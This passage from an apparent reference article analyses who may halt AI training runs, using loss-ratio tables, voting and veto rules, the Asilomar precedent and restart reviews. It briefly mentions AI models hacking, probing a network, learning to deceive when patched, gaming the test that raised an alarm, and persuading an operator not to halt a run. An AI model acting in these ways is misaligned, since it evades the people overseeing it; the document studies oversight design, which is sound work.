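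A long delay may also harm the public. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, so postponing it would mean more deaths. We can use this to roughly estimate the loss ratio. With a world population of about 8.3 billion, a disaster that killed everyone would cause as many deaths as about 49,000 days (134 years) of delay. The next table divides that figure by the length of the delay and multiplies it by the chance that a missed stop leads to such a disaster.

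| Delay to the benefits | Loss ratio if a missed stop always kills everyone | If it does so 1 time in 100 | If it does so 1 time in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.2 million | 12,000 | 120 |
| 1 day | 49,000 | 490 | 4.9 |
| 2 weeks | 3,500 | 35 | 0.35 |
| 6 weeks | 1,200 | 12 | 0.12 |
| 1 year | 130 | 1.3 | 0.013 |

A year's delay does nearly 9,000 times as much harm as an hour's, so showing that a brief pause does little harm is weak evidence that a long one would too. Where the ratio of a missed stop's harm to a wrong stop's harm is below 1, the wrong stop is worse.

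Several of the table's assumptions are debatable. One is that superintelligence would end nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived, which exaggerates the harm of delay. Another is that stopping work for a day delays the benefits by a day. If a six-week stop delayed them by only two or three days, as Lifland projects for dangerous capabilities, the middle column's ratio would be about 200 instead of 12.

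### How bad is a missed stop?

The third premise is only that a missed stop *may* be disastrous, but the loss ratio depends on the average harm. The July hack by OpenAI's models was a serious failure, but the industry recovered from it. Suppose 999 in every 1,000 missed stops are like that and do 10 units of harm each, while the remaining one does a million. The average harm is about 1,010 units, and 99% of it comes from the single disaster.

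The loss ratio is therefore almost proportional to the probability of a kind of event that has never happened. Two engineers who differ a hundredfold about that probability will differ almost a hundredfold about the loss ratio, and neither has the data to show whose estimate is closer.

Bostrom's paper also counts only people who are already alive. For anyone who gives weight to future generations, extinction is far worse than the deaths of 8.3 billion people, so the loss ratio is higher. Bostrom cites his own 2003 paper, which showed that on this view even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* explains that he had planned to analyse this view too but left it for future work "which might never get done".

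On Bostrom's narrower view, the asymmetry reverses when a stop is permanent. If people never build a superintelligence that would have been safe, each person loses 1,360 years of expected life. If they launch a dangerous one that they could never have made safe, each loses 40 years. The wrong stop is then 34 times as bad as the missed one, so Bostrom's simplest model, which only compares launching now with never launching, favours launching at any risk up to 97%.

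### When there are only hours to decide

Bostrom's models concern decisions made over months and years. But when a decision has to be made within hours, consulting colleagues takes up part of the time available. Suppose five equally informed people share the right to halt an AI run, and it takes an hour to find out whether a second one is alarmed. Some harms will occur within that hour that the any-one rule would have prevented, because the first holder to become alarmed would have stopped the run.

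The next table gives the loss ratio at which a project should act on the first alarm instead of waiting for a second. As before, each holder is right 84.1% of the time and one run in 100 is dangerous.

| Share of dangers that strike within the hour | Loss ratio needed to act on one alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 14,800 |
| 1% | 3,100 |
| 10% | 380 |
| 50% | 80 |

If even one danger in 100 is that fast, the required ratio falls by almost four-fifths. A stop that lasts only while people consult one another is also among the least disruptive. The case for letting one person act is therefore much stronger when a model is probing a network than when a reviewer dislikes the results of last month's evaluation.

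A faster pace of research makes both errors more harmful. Take the run worth 100 units again, and suppose that if it is dangerous, it has a 20% chance of doing its damage during a two-week investigation. Pausing gives up 5 units and avoids an expected loss of 10. Now suppose AI research speeds up, so that two weeks bring eight weeks' worth of progress. The pause gives up 20 units, that chance rises to 59%, and the expected loss avoided is about 30. Pausing is still worthwhile, but it avoids only about 1.5 times what it gives up, down from twice. If investigators also worked four times as fast, perhaps with the help of AI, they would need only three and a half days, and the pause would again give up 5 units.

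Close rivals increase the loss from a stop without making the run any more dangerous. If they doubled that loss from 20 to 40, the lab would do better to keep the run going while it investigated. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use part of its lead for extra precautions, because such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he thinks nobody has much of a lead at present. He suggests that two closely matched countries agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest AI centres are idle.

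Speed and rivalry therefore affect the loss ratio differently for short and long stops. A danger that could strike within the hour makes an hour's halt more valuable, and the halt still uses up little of a company's lead. A company may lose its position during a halt of several weeks, but its staff also have plenty of time to consult one another in that period.

### Views on pausing, and on who may pause

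Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project want a low bar for stopping AI development as a whole. They do not believe researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. Their main aim is to prevent anyone from developing AI that could threaten humanity's existence until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. If China refused to negotiate a slowdown, they would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing to China. Given their view of the danger, even a pause of years could have a high loss ratio.

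Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible. He instead proposes a legal version of Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model may help improve later ones. The legal wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it. Because the wait restricts only one use of the model, it should be less disruptive than halting all work on it.

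The critic David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, thinks the companies can slow down without new laws. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he advised them to pace themselves, but to stop asking for an exemption from competition law or for an approval process that would override product liability. He argued that liability and market pressure already discipline them. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him on fears of AI: "I think this is becoming a panic." After Amodei's second essay, he called the plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*), meaning that big labs can afford the fixed costs of compliance, while firms with many small custom models cannot.

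The objection about fixed costs has some force against mandatory audits and risk assessments, but less against a halt right, which is fairly cheap to grant and becomes expensive mainly when people use it. Liability is a weaker safeguard against the largest harms, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. If an accident did ten times as much damage as the company could pay for, the company's own loss ratio would be about a tenth of the public's. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability for this kind of reason, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

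These views all concern how far to slow AI down. When Sacks, Amodei and Lifland discuss who should decide, they disagree about whether it should be companies or governments. Sacks would leave the decision with the companies. Amodei would let the government block training runs and releases that pose an unacceptable risk, under a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so poor. He still supports giving the government this power, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the risks in the public interest.

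None of these positions determines how many people inside a company should be able to halt its work. Bostrom's comparison of pauses by a leading developer, a government and an international agreement doesn't address that question either. Someone who wants a long international pause could still prefer a majority vote on each training run, and Sacks could consistently approve of a company that chose to let every engineer stop a run.

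In practice, though, a company may find it hard to separate the two questions. VandeHei and Allen report that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training the most powerful models entirely. Under the any-one rule, a single employee who sincerely held that view could halt every such run without noticing a problem in any of them. The most worried employee would then set the company's policy on pausing AI, whatever Amodei or the board thought.

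### How long a stop can one alarm justify?

The next table combines estimates of the harm from delay with the thresholds for acting on an alarm. It shows the longest delay to AI's benefits that each kind of alarm would justify, for two estimates of the chance that failing to stop a dangerous run kills everyone. It assumes that one run in 100 is dangerous and that there is time to consult.

| Alarm | Loss ratio needed | Longest delay, if the chance is 1 in 100 | Longest delay, if it is 1 in 10,000 |
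|---|---|---|---|
| One, where only one of 100 people could see the danger | 11 | 6 weeks | 11 hours |
| One of five equally informed holders | 14,800 | 48 minutes | 28 seconds |
| Two of five | 525 | 22 hours | 13 minutes |
| Three of five | 19 | 26 days | 6 hours |

The lone witness can justify a delay more than 1,000 times as long as the lone dissenter can. If a stop delayed the field by only a fraction of its own length, as Lifland's projection suggests, each stop could last longer than the table shows. A company that also counted losing its lead would accept only a shorter stop.

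If a missed stop has a 1-in-100 chance of killing everyone, the arguments support a loss ratio of roughly 12,000 for a delay of an hour, 500 for a day, 35 for two weeks, 12 for six weeks, and close to 1 for a year. If the disaster is 100 times less likely, these ratios are 100 times smaller. Counting the interests of future generations makes them larger, perhaps enormously. For a stop that never ends, Bostrom's simplest assumptions give a ratio of 1/34.

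## How can a halt right be designed so that one person does not decide alone?

One person's alarm can justify stopping AI work for an hour far more easily than for six weeks. A project can therefore split the decision, so that any one holder can start a short stop but only a group can turn it into a long one. The most alarmed person still decides whether the work pauses, but not for how long. (The calculations in this section are this reference's own unless the text names a source.)

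### Five ways to limit a halt

In a staged pause, any holder of the halt right can stop a run for a short fixed time, such as a day. The other holders then review the evidence, and only the group can extend the stop. False alarms interrupt the work just as often, but each does much less harm. Missed stops become more common because the group can overrule a correct alarm.

A pause can also expire unless someone renews it. If the person who raised the alarm can keep renewing it alone, that person can stop the work indefinitely, as under the any-one rule. If a second holder must agree to the renewal, a long stop requires alarms from two holders. Expiry matters most when the group doesn't reach a decision. Suppose this happens in one review in ten, perhaps because a key person is away. If the pause then expires, about 10% of dangerous runs restart. If it lasts until the group lifts it, about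 6% of sound runs stay stopped. Automatic expiry therefore leads to fewer wrong stops but more missed stops.

A project could instead require several alarms to stop work. This reduces wrong stops of every length but increases missed stops, as the earlier table for five holders showed. It also leaves the work running while the first alarmed person looks for a second, so it suits slow dangers better than fast ones. One alarm could be enough to stop work for an hour, with two needed for a longer stop.

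Some halts can be limited by area, as with OpenAI's monitors, which pause single jobs through Control Room. Suppose a project runs five separate jobs, and each of five holders can halt only one of them. On average, false alarms stop 15.9% of the sound work, compared with 57.8% if any holder could stop everything. But each job depends on one person, who misses a danger 15.9% of the time, whereas five people who could all see the danger would all miss it 0.01% of the time. If the other four could not have seen the danger anyway, the limit loses no protection. Limiting halts by area doesn't help with a single training run, because all its parts stop together.

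The remaining design keeps the work stopped until the holders have combined their evidence and judged that it can resume. Compared with the any-one rule, a pooled review leads to fewer wrong stops but more missed ones. The size of both effects depends on how strong a case for safety the group demands.

### Sixty days or one

This example, calculated for this reference, uses the five independent holders from earlier and values sound work at +1 and dangerous work at −1. At least one of the five raises a false alarm over sound work 57.8% of the time. If one alarm stops the work for 60 days, sound work is delayed by 0.578 × 60 = 34.7 days on average.

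Now suppose one alarm buys only a one-day pause. At the end of the day the five average their estimates, and the work stays stopped for the other 59 days only if the average is below zero. That happens to sound work 1.27% of the time, so the average loss is

0.578 × 1 + 0.0127 × 59 = 1.3 days.

But the group misses more dangers. Under the 60-day rule, dangerous work continued 0.01% of the time. Now it continues whenever the group's average is above zero, which happens about 1.3% of the time.

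The group can recover most of that protection by requiring an average above 0.5 before the work resumes. Missed stops then fall to about 0.04%, but up to 13% of sound work stays stopped, and the average loss rises to about eight days. If one run in 100 is dangerous, this stricter test is worthwhile only when a missed stop is more than about 900 times as bad as a 60-day wrong stop. If half of runs are dangerous, a missed stop needs to be only nine times as bad.

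| Rule | Average loss to sound work | Dangerous work that continues |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm stops work for 60 days | 34.7 days | 0.01% |
| Two alarms stop work for 60 days | 10.9 days | 0.28% |
| One alarm for a day, a second alarm for the other 59 | 11.3 days | 0.28% |
| One alarm for a day, then a majority of the original opinions | 2.4 days | 3.1% |
| One alarm for a day, then the average must be above 0 | 1.3 days | 1.3% |
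| One alarm for a day, then the average must be above 0.5 | 8.2 days | 0.04% |
| One alarm for a day, then the average of ten estimates, five of them new | 0.6 days | 0.09% |

### What the pause has to produce

A review that only recounts the original opinions decides no better than an immediate majority vote. Suppose two of the five were alarmed in the morning and three were calm. If nobody learns anything during the day, they vote the same way in the evening and the run restarts. The final decisions match those of an immediate majority vote, with 3.1% wrong stops and 3.1% missed stops, but the day's pause raises the average loss for sound work from 1.9 days to 2.4. The pause still protects against a danger that would have struck that day.

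Averaging the holders' estimates works better than a vote even without new evidence, because a vote doesn't record how worried or confident each person is. New evidence helps more. If each of the five holders spends the day making a second estimate independent of the first, averaging all ten estimates gives fewer errors of both kinds than averaging the original five.

But engineers on the same project will seldom judge independently. If their errors correlate at 0.5, as in the earlier examples, the one-day pause followed by averaging loses about six days of sound work and misses about 10% of dangers. The 60-day rule would lose about 25 days but miss only 1.5%. Adding a sixth colleague who has read the same reports would barely lower the 10%. Adding a new test would halve it, even if the test were no more accurate than one engineer, provided that it was independent of what they have all read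 and the group gave it its proper weight. A group that pauses for a day should therefore use the day to run a new test.

### A "no" that is not a veto

Under the any-one rule, a holder can only let the run continue or stop it. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) studies a rule that adds a milder objection. Members consent, dissent or veto, and a reform passes if a majority consents and nobody vetoes. If we apply this to a halt right and treat continuing the run as the reform, the any-one rule corresponds to unanimity, where anyone who does not consent blocks the reform.

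In their simplest example, three people each receive a private signal about the reform that is right two-thirds of the time. All three dislike both kinds of mistake equally, so they should adopt the reform if at least two signals are good. Under unanimity, someone with a bad signal sometimes consents anyway, for the same reason as Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors, and the group makes the decision its signals support only about 88% of the time. When people can dissent without blocking the reform, those with bad signals do so, and the vote count reveals all the signals. The group then always makes the decision its signals support, although that decision can still be wrong.

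A veto is right when one bad signal outweighs good signals from everybody else. At even odds and with equal losses, this requires

r(bad) ≥ r(good)^(n−1),

where r is how many times likelier a signal is when it is true than when it is false, and n is the size of the group. For the five engineers, r is 5.3 for either signal, and 5.3 to the fourth power is about 790. An ordinary alarm is therefore far too weak for a veto. A log entry that is 1,000 times likelier on a dangerous run would justify one.

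The milder objection works only if people expect each other to use it. Bouton and colleagues find a second equilibrium in which nobody dissents without vetoing, and the group then does no better than under unanimity. Their rule also lets anyone who prefers the status quo whatever the evidence block the reform, such as an employee who wants all frontier training to end. They suggest, without proof, that a different rule could handle such cases by passing the reform if a majority consents and no more than a set number of people object strongly. If that number were one, a single employee could not block the reform alone.

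Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) tested these predictions in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*. They ran 48 sessions at the University of Bonn, each with 18 participants who played 50 rounds in groups of nine. A computer secretly chose a red jar or a blue jar, each participant saw one ball drawn from it, and the group voted on the jar's colour. Everyone earned more if the group was right. Under unanimity, a single vote for red decided the group's answer, just as a single halt stops the work.

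In one setting, a ball's colour matched its jar's 70% of the time. In the other, a single red ball was decisive even against eight blue ones, because it was 30 times more likely to come from the red jar, while eight blue balls together were only 16 times more likely to come from the blue jar. The table gives the share of wrong decisions in the last 25 rounds.

| Rule | Balls equally informative | One red ball decisive |
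|---|---|---|
| Majority with veto | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| Unanimity | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| Simple majority | 12.3% | 29.3% |
| Majority with veto, different labels | 36.3% | 15.7% |

When the balls were equally informative, groups that used majority rule with a veto made a third as many mistakes as groups under unanimity. Even a group that used its signals perfectly would have been wrong 9.9% of the time. When one red ball was decisive, the veto and unanimity did about equally well (the difference was not statistically significant), and simple majority did much worse. So majority rule with a veto did well in both settings, while each of the simpler rules did badly in one.

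The last row shows how much the wording matters. The rule was the same, but the choices were "blue", "abstain" and "red", and a vote for red worked as a veto. When the balls were equally informative, participants who had seen a red ball vetoed 28% of the time, up from 2%, and mistakes almost tripled. An AI project that gave its staff only a button marked "unsafe" might see the same effect. It would do better to offer an obvious way to record an ordinary doubt and a separate control for stopping the run.

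Unlike these participants, engineers can talk to one another and seldom know exactly how reliable their signals are. In theory, people who can talk and who weigh the two errors alike should do just as well under unanimity as under majority rule with a veto. Bouton and colleagues note that majority rule with a veto keeps its advantage when people weigh the errors differently enough.

### From a moratorium to Asilomar

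The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that by the summer of 1973, researchers had put genes for resistance to an antibiotic into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Scientists at a conference that year asked the National Academy of Sciences to address the risks, and its president sought help from the biochemist Paul Berg. In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked researchers everywhere to stop certain genetic experiments. Seven months later, scientists at a conference agreed that most of the work could resume.

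The open letter that followed, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), called for a halt to two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself. For a third type, which combined animal DNA with bacterial DNA, the signatories asked researchers only to weigh their plans carefully. The halt would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them. The signatories also called for an international meeting in early 1975. They acknowledged that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

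The signatories had no power to stop anyone, so any laboratory that thought the experiments safe could have carried on, as in the original form of the unilateralist's curse. Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that many scientists protested, but every laboratory observed the moratorium. Bostrom and colleagues cite the moratorium as a case in which people facing the curse created a new procedure for deciding together.

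The conference met at Asilomar, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975, with 155 participants, 21 of them from the news media. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues describe the process in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. Groups of experts wrote working papers beforehand. In their free time, participants held unplanned workshops on designing bacteria that would be safer to experiment on. The organisers drafted a statement at the end of the third day, and participants debated each section on the last day and voted on amendments by a show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could go ahead if experimenters took enough care to contain it.

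The conference therefore did more than count the opinions people had held in July, because its participants developed safer ways to do some experiments. They could then set conditions for each type of work instead of simply allowing or forbidding it. In July 1976, the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that assigned each type of experiment one of four levels of laboratory security and one of three levels of biological safety. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines could change as researchers gained experience.

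In hindsight, the moratorium may have been a mistake. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health. But those at Asilomar had little data, and some prominent participants opposed the conclusion that research should proceed under strict guidelines. Berg, who was the main organiser and so not a neutral judge, credits the process with winning the public's trust. The National Library of Medicine says the moratorium slowed research only briefly.

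He doubted that the same approach would settle later disputes, which often involved economic self-interest and deep ethical conflict. AI companies have a lot of money at stake in restarting their work. The biologists also wanted to continue their research, but they had called for the halt themselves and settled the matter before lasting opposition formed. A company could copy the preset date, the narrow halt and the written evidence, but it would have to find reviewers with less to gain from a restart.

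### Who may restart the work?

Hastings-Woodhouse would give that decision to the board of her imagined government project, a group of technical experts under civilian leadership. The technical teams would have to present the board with a safety case before training resumed after a pause. A model would need the approval of a supermajority of the board to pass certain checkpoints, such as the start of its internal use, while a simple majority could make less risky decisions that were easier to reverse.

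Requiring a supermajority to proceed has the same effect as requiring only a few alarms to stop. If a five-member board needed four votes to proceed, two votes against would stop a run. With members as accurate as the five engineers, the board would block 18.1% of sound runs and let through 0.28% of dangerous ones, the same error rates as a rule that stops work on two alarms.

Hastings-Woodhouse's restart standard could turn short stops into long ones. She accepts that nobody can yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. A false alarm over such a model could therefore halt a sound run for months, because the team could not produce the safety case needed to restart it. Her rule that longer pauses need more senior approval can conflict with this standard. If no senior person has approved an extension and no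 team has finished a safety case, the approval rule favours restarting while the restart standard favours waiting. A project that adopted both would have to say which takes priority.

It would also have to decide what counts as fixing the problem. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against hasty patches, because training a model out of a visible fault can teach it to deceive. If a run could restart as soon as the model passed the test that raised the alarm, the team would have a reason to train the model to pass that test. Passing a different test, chosen by people outside the team, would be better evidence that the problem was fixed.

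She considers a weaker version of the halt right, in which staff could only request a pause and the compliance or risk team would have to review the request quickly. Nobody could stop work alone, even for an hour, but a dangerous run would continue during the review. Because nobody can rule out a loss of control within hours or minutes, she thinks the most cautious policy is to let staff stop the work immediately. The person who carries out the staff's orders would have no contact with the model, so the model could not talk that person out of a halt.

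In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose halting training runs when they exceed a set limit on computing power, possibly through chips that shut down automatically, rather than when someone raises an alarm. They prefer this limit to tests for dangerous abilities because such tests can miss unknown kinds of failure. A panel of experts would still exercise judgement, but mostly in advance, by revising the limit as more efficient methods let developers do more with less computing power. Such a limit would stop safe runs above it and miss dangerous runs below it, regardless of how many people were alarmed.

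### When the lone dissenter is right

One weakness of group review is that managers who want the work to restart can choose the reviewers, set the deadline and keep asking until the person who raised the alarm gives in. That person may also be right. In the Bonn experiment, when one red ball was decisive, groups deciding by simple majority made nearly three times as many mistakes as groups that required unanimity.

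Averaging can outweigh a dissenter's concern even when nobody pressures them to agree. Suppose an engineer has read a worrying log and puts the run's value at −3, while four colleagues who have not read it each put it at +1. The average is +0.2, so the run restarts, even though the colleagues' estimates don't take the log into account. The group should not count those estimates until all four colleagues have read the log.

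The choice of reviewers matters too. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to take an action may leave out people who thought it a bad idea and so never acquired the means. Similarly, engineers who distrusted a training run may have moved to other work, leaving a more optimistic team to review the alarm. Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether a group should give a vote to someone who will ignore the result. A manager who intends to restart the run regardless of the decision should not be a reviewer.

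Hastings-Woodhouse models her process for handling dissent on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. Three people review a professional disagreement, ideally people with technical knowledge of the issue who are outside the dissenter's chain of command. The dissenter can appeal, and can stay anonymous by sending a representative. Similar channels elsewhere often go unused because staff fear retaliation, which has occasionally happened even at agencies that forbid it. Legal protection is also uncertain, because the US law that covers government contractors protects those who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove for AI. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that Congress could instead protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

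An appeal gives the dissenter a lot of protection if the second panel has its own evidence. In the example of the one-day pause, if the dissenter appeals whenever the first five people vote to restart, five others take another day and average their own independent estimates. The run restarts only if both groups clear it. Missed stops fall from about 1.3% to 0.03%, while the average loss to sound work rises from 1.3 days to 2.3. Both figures are better than if the first group had to demand an average above 0.5, although the appeal takes twice as many people. The appeal would add much less if the second panel only reread the first panel's file.

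Repeated reviews at the managers' request have the opposite effect. Suppose they can call a new review each week, with new reviewers and new evidence, and the run restarts the first time a group clears it. Each group wrongly clears a dangerous run 1.3% of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten groups does so is 12%. The most optimistic group then decides, which is the unilateralist's curse in its original form. A project can prevent this by allowing another review only when there is new evidence and requiring reviewers to weigh it together with everything the earlier groups found.
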